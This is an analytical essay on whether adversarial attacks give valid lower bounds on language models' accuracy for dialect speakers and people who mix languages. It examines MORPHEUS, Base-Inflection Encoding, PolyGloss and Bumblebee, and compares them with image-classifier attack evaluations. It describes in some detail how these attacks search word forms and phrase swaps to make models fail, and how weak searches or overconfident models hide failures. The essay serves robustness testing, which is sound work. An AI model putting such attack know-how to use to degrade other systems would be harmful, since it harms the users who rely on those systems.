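In question answering, the drop in score depended heavily on whether the model could decline to answer. A version of BERT trained on SQuAD 1.1, where every question has an answer, fell only from 93.14 to 82.79 on the same answerable questions. The version trained on SQuAD 2.0 had learned that some questions have no answer, and the altered word endings often pushed it towards that response. Tan and colleagues conclude that such models "will inadvertently discriminate" against second-language speakers.

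That may well be true, but the attacked score is poor evidence for it, because the real score could be much higher. The 7-point loss from random forms is better evidence of harm to users, although the baseline, unlike real speakers, alters every eligible word at random.

The attack's search method also affects the score. Tan and colleagues tried a version that picks the worst form of each word separately, regardless of earlier changes. It reduced SpanBERT's score on the answerable questions only to 74.38, compared with 69.47 for the usual version. Using only the separate-word version would have given a lower bound almost 5 points too high.

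Attacking one model also reveals little about the worst case for another. Over all of SQuAD 2.0, including the unanswerable questions, MORPHEUS reduced BERT's score from 81.52 to 67.24. BERT scored 75.54 on the examples MORPHEUS had found for SpanBERT and 78.87 on random word forms. SpanBERT scored 73.26 on its own adversarial examples and 82.49 on BERT's. Examples found for the other model were somewhat harder than random ones but far easier than those found for the model itself, so testers who want a lower bound have to attack each model separately.

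Tan and colleagues then trained the models to resist these attacks. Running MORPHEUS on a whole training set would have taken too long, so they counted how often each type of word form appeared in their existing adversarial examples. They used those frequencies to make four altered copies of every training example, and trained the models further on the originals and the copies. After one pass through this data, SpanBERT scored 82.76 on answerable questions under a new attack, up from 69.47, while its score on the original wording fell from 88.52 to 86.80. Transformer-big rose from 20.57 to 31.43 under attack and fell from 43.16 to 39.84 on the original sentences.

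The frequencies came from attacks on the test questions, which might have given the retrained models an unfair advantage. But when the researchers chose word forms uniformly at random instead, SpanBERT still scored 83.15 on the old adversarial examples, compared with 85.17 with the frequencies. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on varied endings rather than from the particular frequencies used.

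If the ranking claim holds, the retrained SpanBERT should do better than the original on text with non-standard endings. The paper doesn't test this on text by real speakers.

### Whether people write like this

Tan and colleagues asked people to judge the adversarial examples. They took 130 from each of the two datasets, choosing only ones that had lowered scores by more than 50 points of F1 or 15 of BLEU. Three crowdworkers compared each altered sentence with the original, and said who could have written the altered one and how likely it was that the two meant the same. One group of raters were native speakers of US English who had passed a fluency test. The other group was open to crowdworkers of any language background.

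| Judgement | Questions, native raters | Questions, unrestricted raters | News, native raters | News, unrestricted raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A native speaker could have written it | 12% | 23% | 26% | 33% |
| A second-language speaker | 43% | 54% | 42% | 53% |
| A beginner | 32% | 17% | 23% | 10% |
| No human | 14% | 6% | 9% | 4% |
| Same meaning at least somewhat likely | 84% | 93% | 89% | 94% |

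The paper's headline figure, that about 95% of the examples could plausibly have come from a human, is from the unrestricted raters. Native speakers were harder to convince, especially by the questions. Tan and colleagues suggest that non-native speakers are more forgiving because they know what learners' mistakes look like. That seems plausible, but more forgiving raters aren't necessarily more accurate. Changes from "is" or "are" to "am" or "been" accounted for 48% of the implausible examples.

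The wording of the question probably helped too. The researchers mentioned second-language speakers so that the raters would consider them, and asked who *could* have written a sentence, which is a weaker test than asking whether anyone would. They also didn't choose raters for their knowledge of African American or Singapore English. The ratings are better evidence that the examples resemble learners' English than that they are linked to any dialect people speak natively.

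Tan and colleagues acknowledge that MORPHEUS finds errors that make a particular model perform worse, not errors that second-language speakers make, so some of its examples are unrealistic. For instance, plural nouns and "-ing" verbs are much more common in the adversarial examples than in the original questions. The benchmark *BLiSS 1.0* (2025) instead takes its errors from millions of corrected sentences written by learners, whether or not those errors make a model perform worse.

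Unrealistic variants can only make the bound too low, so this admission is less damaging to the bound claim than it sounds. The bigger problem is that people write sentences MORPHEUS can't produce. Raters who look at the attack's output could find every example natural and still not detect that these sentences are missing.

The appendices of the 2020 papers contain some sentences from real speakers. MORPHEUS could turn "I have tried it already" into "I have try it already", which is a real post from a Singapore forum. But it can't turn "I only want to go shopping" into "I want to shopping only", also from Singapore, because that requires dropping a word and changing the word order. It also can't produce the double negative in "he don't do nothing", from an interview with an African American speaker, because it never replaces one word with a different one.

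Some of these other features greatly reduce models' performance. In *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks*, Pan, Choi and colleagues (2025) applied dialect rules to multiple-choice questions and traced the loss in performance to individual rules. Three of the most harmful were leaving out "is" or "are", using "it" for "there" in sentences like "there is a problem", and using "y'all". Each accounted for at least 45% of the loss from the whole dialect on the questions where it applied. None of the three changes a word ending, so a model could pass MORPHEUS and still fail on all of them. Chen and colleagues tested newer models on email tasks in 2026 and likewise attribute part of the loss to variation beyond isolated grammatical slips.

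### Base-Inflection Encoding

The result that Tan and Joty cite comes from *Mind Your Inflections! Improving NLP for Non-Standard Englishes with Base-Inflection Encoding* (Tan, Joty and colleagues, 2020), which used a different way of making models robust, changing how text enters the model. A language model receives text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. BERT's usual tokeniser, WordPiece, may treat "take" and "took" as two unrelated tokens, so the model has to learn from data that they are forms of the same verb.

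Base-Inflection Encoding replaces each inflected noun, verb or adjective with its base form and adds a symbol for the grammatical information. "Took" becomes "take" followed by a symbol for the past tense. WordPiece then processes the result as usual. If someone writes "He want" instead of "He wants", the token "want" stays the same and only the symbol disappears.

This made BERT much harder to attack. On MNLI, a test in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another, MORPHEUS reduced the accuracy of the standard version from 83.44% to 58.70%. With the new encoding, accuracy fell from 83.01% to 76.11%. On the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0, the standard version's score fell from 74.58 to 61.37, while the new version's fell only from 74.50 to 71.33.

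Tan and colleagues wanted to know whether this robustness carried over to real dialects. They found very few labelled datasets for testing both versions on a task in each dialect, so they measured how well BERT could predict dialect text instead. The usual measure is *perplexity*. A model with a perplexity of 10 is about as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between ten equally likely tokens. Perplexity normally requires a model that predicts each token from the ones before it, but BERT predicts hidden tokens from the text on both sides.

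The equivalent for BERT is *pseudo-perplexity*, which *Masked Language Model Scoring* (2019) also proposed for evaluating models of this type. Tan and colleagues hid a random 15% of the tokens and recorded the probability that BERT gave to each hidden one. If $M$ is the set of hidden tokens and $N$ is the number of tokens in the text before WordPiece splits them further, then

$$\text{pseudo-perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{0.15\,N}\sum_{t \in M} \log P(w_t \mid \text{visible tokens})\right)$$

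They used two collections of text. The first consists of interviews with African Americans born between 1891 and 2005, which came to just under 50,000 lines once the researchers had removed the interviewers' speech. The second is 2.2 million lines from the computer help section of HardwareZone, a Singaporean forum. They trained one copy of BERT with each encoding on Wikipedia and a collection of books, and neither copy received any extra training on dialect. (The books may include some African American fiction, as the researchers point out.)

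They report that the new encoding reduced pseudo-perplexity on dialect text to between 50% and 65% of the standard model's. The figures in their appendix show slightly smaller reductions, with 52.67 against 92.58 for the Singapore forum (57%) and 9.84 against 13.92 for the interviews (71%). Even so, this looks like a large improvement on text the model hadn't trained on.

### Where the improvement comes from

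Most of the improvement disappears if one counts words the same way for both models. The new encoding turns an inflected word into two tokens, so the same interviews contain 1,144,803 tokens under the standard encoding and 1,320,730 under the new one. The sum in the formula, before division by the number of tokens, is almost identical, at 452,269 for the standard model and 453,031 for the new one. The new model therefore predicted the interviews as a whole slightly worse, but its score per token was better because the sum was divided by 15% more tokens.

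Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* warns that how text is split into tokens directly affects perplexity. The table below gives the published figures alongside a recalculation, not in the paper, that divides every total by the number of tokens under the standard encoding. The table includes two simplified encodings that the researchers also tried.

| Encoding | Interviews, published | Interviews, same token count | Forum, published | Forum, same token count |
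|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 13.92 | 13.9 | 92.58 | 92.6 |
| Base form and grammatical symbol | 9.84 | 14.0 | 52.67 | 89.9 |
| Base form and dummy symbol | 8.96 | 12.6 | 48.66 | 82.2 |
| Base form only | 13.27 | 13.3 | 85.43 | 85.4 |

With the same token count, the full encoding makes no real difference on the interviews and gives a 3% improvement on the forum. The 3% figure assumes that the forum totals for the first two rows were accidentally swapped in the appendix, since the published perplexities only make sense if the totals are swapped back.

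After a reviewer raised the issue, Tan and colleagues considered using the same count, but decided that it would unfairly penalise their encoding for producing longer sequences, because the new model has more symbols to predict and every prediction adds to the total. But the standard model also has to predict the grammatical information when it chooses "took" over "take". The two encodings carry nearly the same information, so it seems fairer to compare their totals for the same text.

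The scores may even be biased in favour of the new encoding. Kauf and Ivanova (2023), in *A Better Way to Do Masked Language Model Scoring*, found that scores of this kind are too high for words that a model splits into several tokens. "Souvenir" is a fairly unlikely word in most sentences, but BERT can easily guess its first piece given the other two. Similarly, a visible past-tense symbol reveals that the hidden token before it is a verb.

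The encoding narrows the gap between dialect and standard text, but mainly because the model that uses it predicts standard text less well, which does little to help dialect speakers. On standard English, that model's published pseudo-perplexity is 7.92, slightly worse than the standard model's 7.72. With the same token count it is much worse, at about 10.8.

One simplified encoding replaces all the grammatical symbols with a single dummy symbol, which shows that a word has an ending but not which one. On MNLI, this version withstood MORPHEUS better than the full encoding (80.17% against 76.11%). The paper's main text says that grammatical information helps reduce perplexity on dialects, which suggests that the dummy-symbol version should do worse on dialect text. If so, the more robust model would be the less capable one, and the original evidence for the ranking claim would contradict it.

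The appendix shows no such reversal, because the dummy version has the lowest pseudo-perplexity on both dialects. Tan and colleagues discount this result because a symbol that never changes is very easy to predict, and they base their statement about grammar on the version with base forms only. They didn't attack that version. It would probably be very robust, because "want", "wants" and "wanted" all become the same token, yet its published dialect scores are much worse than the full encoding's. If it is that robust, those scores would show a reversal after all, though the token counts would again be the cause.

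### What the perplexity result supports

Even if the published figures are accurate, they are not evidence for the lower-bound claim. BERT's 76.11% on MNLI under attack is an accuracy and the 9.84 on the interviews is a pseudo-perplexity, so neither can be a lower bound on the other.

The figures could support only the ranking claim, and only weakly, because there are just two main models to compare and chance alone would rank them correctly half the time. The researchers also used different copies of BERT for the two measurements. They attacked copies trained to answer questions or judge sentence pairs, but measured perplexity on copies trained to fill in hidden words.

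The ranking claim also depends on models that predict dialect text better performing tasks in that dialect better. Pan and colleagues provide a little support for this. Of the dialects they simulated, Singapore English raised perplexity the most and generally lowered accuracy the most. But this result compares dialects rather than models.

*A Study of Morphological Robustness of Neural Machine Translation* (Jayanthi and Pratapa, 2021) comes closer to testing the bound claim, because it ran translation models on both adversarial word forms and text by real learners. The attack makes 50 random variants of each sentence and keeps the most harmful one. On news text, it reduced BLEU from 38.33 to 18.50 for translation into English from Russian, and from 48.40 to 33.43 from German.

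For the learners' text, Jayanthi and Pratapa used Russian and German sentences whose errors others had already marked and corrected. They corrected every error except those in word forms, so that only those could affect the translation. They had no human translations, so they measured how closely each output matched the same model's translation of the fully corrected sentence. The BLEU scores were 85.77 for Russian and 89.60 for German, where 100 would mean the errors made no difference. They call the models "quite robust" to learners' errors.

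The scores of 18.50 and 85.77 are on different scales, so comparing them doesn't show that the bound holds. The first measures agreement with a human translation, and even the unaltered Russian sentences scored only 38.33 on that scale. A proper test would attack the learners' corrected sentences and score the results in the same way as the real errors. The experiment does suggest that learners' word-form errors do much less harm than the ones an attack selects. The attacked score may therefore be far below the score these learners would get, even if it is a valid lower bound.

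## Mixing languages within a sentence

A word has only a few endings, but a bilingual speaker can replace almost any word or phrase with one from another language. Code-mixed text therefore has much larger sets of variants than the ones MORPHEUS searches, and scores under attack can be much lower. The attacks used to support the original lower-bound claim reduced one model's accuracy from about 80% to 8%.

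People mix languages, which many researchers call code-switching, mainly in casual settings such as conversation, text messages and social media. Tan and Joty quote a Hindi speaker's "Befitting reply to mere papa ne maaraa" (my father gave a befitting reply). Labelled examples are scarce, partly because even fifteen languages make 105 pairs. *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs* (2025) describes labelled data as limited to specific pairs, with hardly any for pairs that don't include English.

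Natural mixed-language text can be hard to obtain even for Hindi and English, one of the best-studied pairs. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) uses 2,242 synthetic items because natural Hindi–English questions and answers could not be obtained. The items are Hindi text in which some of the nouns, verbs and other content words have been replaced with English words from a dictionary.

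### PolyGloss and Bumblebee

Tan and Joty tested their two attacks mainly on XNLI, a multilingual version of MNLI, where the model decides whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral"). Both attacks take their replacements from a list of other languages.

PolyGloss replaces single English words with translations from bilingual dictionaries. Like MORPHEUS, it works through the sentence and keeps whichever replacements raise the loss most. One result was "He vardı yedi hermanas and no brothers in his family", in which "had" and "seven" are in Turkish and "sisters" is in Spanish.

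A dictionary may translate the wrong sense of a word. In French, a financial bank is a "banque" but a riverbank is a "rive". PolyGloss therefore uses a filter that accepts a word only if it appears in a translation of the whole sentence. The filter also rejects some good words, because the translator may have chosen a synonym.

Bumblebee replaces phrases and needs no dictionary. One XNLI example has the premise "We didn't know where they were going" and the hypothesis "We didn't know where the people were traveling to". The correct label is entailment.

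Bumblebee starts with translations of both sentences into every language on its list. A French version of the hypothesis might be "Nous ne savions pas où les gens allaient". A program called a word aligner then works out which words correspond, pairing "the people" with "les gens" and "were traveling to" with "allaient". Each pair is a possible replacement, and Bumblebee searches through these in the same way as PolyGloss. It produced "We didn't know where les gens allaient" and left the premise in English. The model changed its answer from entailment to neutral, although the French means the same as the English it replaced.

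Swapping phrases can produce word orders that no speaker would use. The French for "red car" is "voiture rouge", but replacing the words one at a time would give "rouge voiture". Bumblebee blocks a replacement if it comes from the same language as the previous word and would break that language's word order. Without this rule, the accuracy of the strongest model on a thirteen-language version of XNLI falls to 5.22% instead of 11.31%. The rule blocks fewer replacements when the attack uses many languages, because it doesn't apply when neighbouring words come from different languages, so the French "rouge" followed by the German "Auto" would pass.

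### A lower bound of 8%

Tan and Joty tested four multilingual models, all now old, trained on the task only with English examples. XNLI has 5,010 test pairs, each in fifteen languages. The random baseline makes replacements without searching for harmful ones.

| Model | Original text | Random mixing | Bumblebee |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 79.85 | 75.04 | 8.18 |
| XLM-R base | 74.06 | 65.19 | 3.53 |
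| mBERT | 65.66 | 59.17 | 4.45 |
| Unicoder | 73.69 | 65.55 | 3.61 |

Random mixing lowers XLM-R large's score by about 5 points, and the attack lowers it by 72. The true drop from random mixing is probably somewhat larger, because the first column averages over all fifteen languages while the attack alters the English version, on which these models do better than average. XLM-R base, for instance, scores 81.32 when the test includes only English and French.

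If every premise of the argument held, a developer would learn from the last column that XLM-R large gets between 8% and 100% of real code-mixed examples right, which doesn't help in deciding whether to release it. XNLI's three labels are equally common, so a program that always answered "neutral" would score 33% however the sentences were worded. That worst-case accuracy is four times the attacked accuracy of XLM-R large, even though XLM-R large is obviously the better model.

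The main reason for the low score is that the attack can use fourteen languages besides English in a single pair of sentences. Tan and Joty call this "extreme code-mixing" and acknowledge that most people who mix languages are bilingual. Some people do mix three, and one of their real examples combines Sarnami, Sranan and Dutch. But the model's score on the worst mixture the attack can make from fifteen languages is a very pessimistic estimate of how well it would work for someone who speaks two.

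The 75% from random mixing suggests that most mixed sentences are much easier than the ones Bumblebee finds, though it isn't an estimate for that person either.

### Fewer languages, higher bounds

In an appendix, Tan and Joty report more useful bounds, which they got by running Bumblebee on XLM-R base with combinations of languages that people in particular places might speak.

| Languages mixed with English | Accuracy under attack |
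|---|---|
| Romanian | 56.26 |
| Hindi | 48.62 |
| Vietnamese | 36.32 |
| Hindi and Urdu | 29.12 |
| Danish, German, Dutch and Swedish | 27.74 |
| Indonesian, Thai, Filipino and Vietnamese | 12.53 |
| All fourteen other XNLI languages | 3.53 |

Of the nineteen languages tested one at a time, Vietnamese gave the lowest score. If every user mixes English with just one of the nineteen, a bound of 36% applies to all of them, provided that the other premises hold. This is ten times the bound from the full attack, because it leaves out sentences that these users would never write.

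Adding languages also lowers the score far more than searching harder does. With Swahili alone, Bumblebee caused XLM-R base to fail on 48.5% of the examples it would otherwise have got right. Keeping three partly altered sentences at each step instead of one raised this only to 49.7%, while adding French and Spanish raised it to 75.7%.

PolyGloss's scores depend just as much on which replacements it allows. On the thirteen-language test, XLM-R large scores 81.10 on the original text, 28.28 under PolyGloss with the filter on, and 6.06 with the filter off. Some of the extra failures without the filter could be cases where a replacement with the wrong sense changed the correct answer.

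Tan and Joty argue that the filter matters mainly because it leaves few words to choose from, about one per language. To test this, they gave the filtered attack 31 languages, and the score fell to 8.76. Valid words can therefore cause most of the drop in score if there are plenty of them. But this result doesn't establish how many of the failures in the unfiltered thirteen-language test came from wrong senses, so 28.28 is the safer of the two figures for that test.

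### Scripts and grammar outside the variant sets

Bumblebee's variant sets are large but leave out much of what people write. The attack normally leaves Hindi words in Devanagari, the script of standard written Hindi. People who mix Hindi with English often type both in Latin letters, so Tan and Joty also ran the attack with the Hindi words converted to Latin letters.

| Model | Hindi in Devanagari | Hindi in Latin letters |
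|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | 61.35 | 41.97 |
| XLM-R base | 48.62 | 30.01 |
| mBERT | 37.70 | 23.41 |
| Unicoder | 49.34 | 30.00 |

A developer who ran only the first test on XLM-R large would report a lower bound of 61%. That bound does not apply to people who type Hindi in Latin letters, because the variant sets contain no Hindi words spelled that way.

There are many such people. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin letters. If 83% of inputs lie outside the variant sets, the formula for incomplete coverage gives a bound of 61 minus 83, which is negative. Not all the messages are code-mixed, so the share for mixed text may differ, but it would have to be far lower for the bound to be useful.

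Tan and Joty preferred the original scripts because there is often no standard way to write these languages in Latin letters. The lack of a standard is also a reason to doubt the 42%, because they took the Latin spellings from dictionaries, while real writers improvise. In the paper's examples by bilinguals, the Hindi word for "this" appears as both "yeh" and "yaha".

Both attacks also miss some grammatical structures, because they start from English and replace parts of it, so the sentence mostly keeps its English structure. Hindi speakers also put English words into Hindi sentences. *Indi-RomCoM* (Das, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Yeh loan ke liye mujhe kya karna padega?" (What do I have to do to get this loan?). Only "loan" is English, and the word order is Hindi. Replacing phrases in the English question one by one would be unlikely to produce this sentence.

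Bilingual speakers mixed languages in similar ways when Tan and Joty asked them to rewrite XNLI sentences. One wrote "consider下", attaching a Chinese particle directly to an English verb. The particle doesn't correspond to any English phrase that Bumblebee could replace.

Some evidence suggests that mixed sentences with the other language's grammar are more natural than those with English grammar, and slightly harder for models. Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Understand, Reason About, and Generate Code-Switched Text?*, had GPT-5.2 write mixed versions of factual questions in sixteen variants of language pair and script. Native speakers rated the naturalness of the versions with the other language's grammar at 3.88 out of 5, against 2.99 for those with English grammar. Across eleven models, the average score was 14.42 on the more natural versions and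 14.94 on the others. The difference is only half a point, but it is in the direction that threatens a lower bound, because an English-based attack leaves out the harder sentences.

### Code-mixed adversarial training

Tan and Joty also trained XLM-R base to cope with mixing. For each English training example, they drew two languages at random, favouring those that had contributed most to successful attacks. They aligned the translations with the English and replaced each phrase with probability one half. They made nine altered copies of every example and trained the model once on the originals and copies together, instead of ten times on the originals, so training took no more steps than usual.

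They compared this with training on English examples and their full translations, and with *domain-adversarial training*, which is meant to remove information about the input's language from the model's internal representations. One test put the premise and hypothesis in different languages, chosen at random.

| Training | Original text | Premise and hypothesis in different languages | Old adversarial examples | New attack, all languages | New attack, Hindi and Urdu |
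|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 74.06 | 66.09 | 3.53 | 3.53 | 29.12 |
| English and translations | 77.25 | 72.01 | 29.44 | 7.04 | 40.63 |
| Domain-adversarial | 51.86 | 35.10 | 33.45 | 6.54 | 17.52 |
| Code-mixed adversarial | 77.10 | 75.46 | 50.21 | 12.63 | 48.20 |

Bumblebee found the old adversarial examples by attacking the English-only model. The model with code-mixed training gets half of them right, but a new attack on that model reduces its accuracy to 12.63%. Reusing the old examples would have given a "lower bound" almost 38 points too high, and any fixed adversarial set can overestimate accuracy in this way.

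The training improved the model's results on every test in the table, including the original text, where adversarial training often hurts performance. It also helped with languages that the model hadn't seen in training for this task. On text where Bumblebee had mixed English with Filipino, the training raised accuracy from 36.96% to 49.14%.

The table supports the ranking claim less well, at least when the variant sets are very large. Under the new attack with all languages, the domain-adversarial model beats the English-only one by 3 points, yet it is 31 points worse when the premise and hypothesis are in different languages. With only Hindi and Urdu, the attack ranks all four models in the same order as that test. mBERT does slightly better than XLM-R base when the attack mixes fifteen languages, but much worse when it mixes English and Hindi, and worse on random mixing. When an attack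 drives every model's score close to zero, the small differences between models seem to be a poor guide to how well they handle ordinary mixing.

None of these tests uses text in which people mixed languages spontaneously, so they can't show whether the rankings hold for real speakers.

### Tests on real mixed text

Two collections of labelled code-mixed data already existed when Tan and Joty wrote. *LinCE* (2020) combines ten datasets in four language pairs. Most of its tasks involve labelling words, for example by language or part of speech, but it also includes sentiment analysis. *GLUECoS* (2020) covers English mixed with Hindi or Spanish and includes question answering and an inference task like XNLI. *A Survey of Code-switching* (2023) notes that many tasks in both consist of tweets, which represent only one kind of mixing, and concludes that nobody knows accurately how well models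 handle code-mixed language.

The inference task in *GLUECoS* allows a rough comparison. In *From Machine Translation to Code-Switching* (2021), mBERT scored 57.88% on it, well above the 37.70% and 23.41% that the same model scored under the Bumblebee attack for English and Hindi. The bound claim predicts this, but the comparison barely tests the claim, because the examples differ from XNLI's and mBERT was trained on mixed examples of the task, while the attacked model was trained only on English.

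More recent evaluations cover newer models and harder tasks, but they mostly use generated text. *CodeMixBench* (2025) had a GPT model write mixed versions of existing benchmarks, including 12,156 multiple-choice questions in eleven language pairs. Winata and colleagues found that GPT-4.1's score on factual questions fell from 40.10 to an average of 36.83 when they mixed the languages. Writing the Hindi in Latin letters instead of Devanagari made almost no difference to GPT-4.1 (37.38 compared with 37.35), but it lowered the score of the smaller of two open OpenAI models from 17.80 to 14.57.

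Das and colleagues tested instructions in four Indian languages mixed with English, all in Latin letters. Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, scored 68.7% on the English versions and 61.2% on the most heavily mixed ones. These results need some caution because the table gives identical figures for three different models, presumably by mistake. By contrast, Abdaljalil, Serpedin and colleagues (2025) found that mixing didn't reduce accuracy on generated logic problems and sometimes increased it (*Evaluating Multilingual and Code-Switched Alignment in LLMs via Synthetic Natural Language Inference*).

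When these studies mix languages without searching for the most damaging mix, any losses in the stronger models are mostly under 10 points, similar to the 5-point loss for XLM-R large. These results don't show how far an attack could lower the same models' scores.

It's also unclear whether generated text is easier or harder than real text. According to *Gradual Code-Switching as Inference-Time Cross-Lingual Representational Alignment for LLMs*, text from language models largely follows natural patterns but tends to give the same word in both languages, which may help a model understand it. If so, scores on generated text could be too high to serve as a bound. But *A Two-Way Street* (Mazumder and Anil, 2026), a survey of 1,451 papers, cites evidence that larger models prefer natural switches between languages to synthetic ones, which would suggest that real text is easier. In *Code-switching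 Speech Recognition Under the Lens* (2025), human raters found that generated text did not fully match spontaneous bilingual speech, and that a language model acting as judge overrated it.

A direct test of the bound claim would compare one model's score under attack with its accuracy on labelled text by real code-mixers, for the same task. *Script Gap* (2025) comes closest, with a comparison of scripts. It tested models on real users' health messages in Indian languages, then repeated the test on HealthBench, a public set of health conversations, with each message in both native script and Latin letters. On HealthBench, Latin letters lowered scores by an average of 5.4 points across five models. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the loss was about 3 points on both datasets, so the effect on the constructed HealthBench messages was a good predictor of the effect on real ones.

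For Hindi and Punjabi, however, the loss was smaller on the converted messages than on the real ones. This may be partly because the real messages differ in content as well as script, but typing errors and improvised spellings could also make real text harder than a clean conversion. If so, a developer who relied on the converted messages would underestimate the loss for speakers of those two languages. An attack on the converted messages would give a lower score, but only a comparison with real text could show whether that score was low enough.

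## Attacks that miss the worst case

Even if the variant sets contain everything people write, a score under attack may be too high to serve as a lower bound on real accuracy, because the attack can miss variants on which the model fails. The worst-case accuracy $W$ can't be higher than the attacked accuracy $A$, which is what a tester reports. If the other premises hold, $W$ can't be higher than the real accuracy $R$ either, but $A$ could still be higher or lower than $R$.

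$A$ will often be below $R$ anyway, because an attack picks harmful wordings on purpose and users don't. But a tester who counts on this is relying on a guess about users instead of the proof.

### How a greedy search goes wrong

Suppose a sentence has eight words whose endings can change, with five forms each, which gives $5^8 = 390{,}625$ versions of the sentence. An attack that changes one word at a time, as MORPHEUS does, tries four new forms of each word, or 32 versions in one pass. With a second pass it tests at most 64, about one in 6,000 of the possible versions.

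This would be enough if each word affected the model independently, because the worst forms of the separate words would then make up the worst sentence. The trouble comes when words interact. Suppose a booking system handles "She wants two tickets" correctly whenever it gives the correct answer a probability above 0.5:

| Version | Probability of the correct answer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| She wants two tickets | 0.80 | right |
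| She want two tickets | 0.82 | right |
| She wants two ticket | 0.85 | right |
| She want two ticket | 0.30 | wrong |

The attack first tries "want", which makes the correct answer more probable, so it restores "wants". The same happens with "ticket", and a second pass changes nothing. The attack ends with the original sentence, which counts as a success for the model.

The worst-case score for this sentence is zero. The random-variant score is three quarters, so the model would do worse on versions drawn at random than it does under attack. The failing version is also plausible, since someone who leaves out one "-s" may well leave out the other.

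An attack that kept the two best candidates at each step would find this failure, but it could miss a similar one involving three words. When Tan and Joty kept three candidates instead of one, they found hardly any more failures in text that mixed English with Swahili. That is mildly reassuring, but both searches build up changes phrase by phrase, so they can miss the same failures.

### Stronger attacks on image classifiers

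Research on images showed how large the gap can be. An attack on an image classifier usually changes many pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. Most attacks choose these changes using the *gradient*, which indicates how the loss responds to a small change in each pixel. From about 2017, researchers proposed many defences that seemed to withstand such attacks.

Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, suspected that some of these defences only made failures harder to find. They call the difference between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss an attack measures its "obscurity" to that attack, which is another name for the search gap. They also point out that a weak attack can only make a model look better than it is, unlike sampling error from a random test set, which can make it look better or worse.

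One of the defences, which had won a competition, cleaned up each image before classifying it. Uesato and colleagues replicated it and tested it on images from ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Its accuracy was 75% on images designed to fool the same classifier without the defence, but fell to 0% when they attacked the classifier and defence together. The reused examples in Tan and Joty's code-mixing tests overstated a model's accuracy in the same way.

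In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them worked by making the gradient useless to an attacker. Athalye and colleagues designed new attacks that defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially. They explain that a defender has to show that no attack can succeed, while an attacker has to find only one that does. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote that most papers proposing defences "are quickly shown to be incorrect".

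*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) retested 49 published models with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks that counts a model as failing on an image if any of the four succeeds. Accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure for every model but one, and more than 10 percentage points lower for 13 of them. One model fell from a reported 66.9% to 26.93%. The variety of attacks mattered because an attack that works well on most models can fail almost completely on another. One of the four left one model with 89.48% accuracy, while another reduced the same model's accuracy to zero.

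The retest also changed the ranking. Of 25 models tested under the same conditions, the one with the highest published score (68.7%) ranked seventeenth under AutoAttack (36.45%). A weak attack can therefore undermine the ranking claim as well as the bound claim.

Not every published figure was badly wrong. The score for the best-known version of *adversarial training*, in which a model learns from adversarial examples made during training, fell only from 47.04% to 44.04%. But nobody could have told from the original scores alone which ones would hold up. Athalye and colleagues list some warning signs of a bad search, such as random sampling that finds failures the attack missed, or a score that doesn't fall when the attack is allowed to make larger changes. A search that shows none of these signs may still be incomplete.

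### Overconfident text models

Text attacks such as MORPHEUS don't need gradients, but they need the model's output to change when a variant is more harmful. A model that is always almost certain of its answer gives them very little information about which variants are more harmful.

A classifier calculates a raw score $l_c$ for each possible answer $c$ and converts the scores into probabilities:

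$$P(c) = \frac{e^{\,l_c/T}}{\sum_i e^{\,l_i/T}}$$

The *temperature* $T$ is normally 1. Lowering it makes the model more confident without changing which answer comes first. Suppose there are two possible answers and the correct one leads by 2. If a new word form reduces the lead to 1.8, the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.88 to 0.86, and the attack keeps the new form. With a temperature of 0.1, both probabilities are above 0.99999998 and round to exactly 1 when stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers, so the attack can't distinguish the two forms.

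*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this matters, using small and now old language models on tasks such as deciding whether a film review is positive. One model got 88.96% of the original reviews right, but only 17.82% under TextFooler, an attack that replaces words. Lowering the model's temperature raised its score under the same attack to 54.35%.

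The two versions give the same answer to every input, so they have the same worst-case accuracy. The extra 36.5 points came entirely from failures that the attack no longer found. Raina and colleagues then adjusted the temperature so that the model's confidence matched how often it was right, used that setting to find adversarial examples, and tested the overconfident model on them. Its accuracy returned to 17.82%.

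Developers can create this illusion by accident. One adversarial training method made models extremely overconfident as a side effect of how it scaled its updates. The resulting model scored 56.54% under TextFooler, which looks like a threefold improvement over ordinary training. After recalibration it scored 18.36%, so almost none of the improvement was real.

Raina and colleagues recommend recalibrating models in every robustness test. This removes one known cause of missed failures, but 17.82% is still only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. They leave tests of large generative models to future work.

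### Checking every variant

The simplest way to get a true lower bound is to try every variant. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, did this for short film reviews, changing each review by up to three synonyms or up to three typing errors, where a typing error replaced a letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They compared the results with those of HotFlip, a common attack they also used for adversarial training.

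| Changes allowed | Training | Original text | Under attack | Every variant checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8 | 71.3 | 69.8 |
| Up to 3 synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0 | 76.8 | 74.6 |
| Up to 3 typing errors | Ordinary | 79.8 | 36.5 | 10.3 |
| Up to 3 typing errors | Adversarial | 79.0 | 74.9 | 25.8 |

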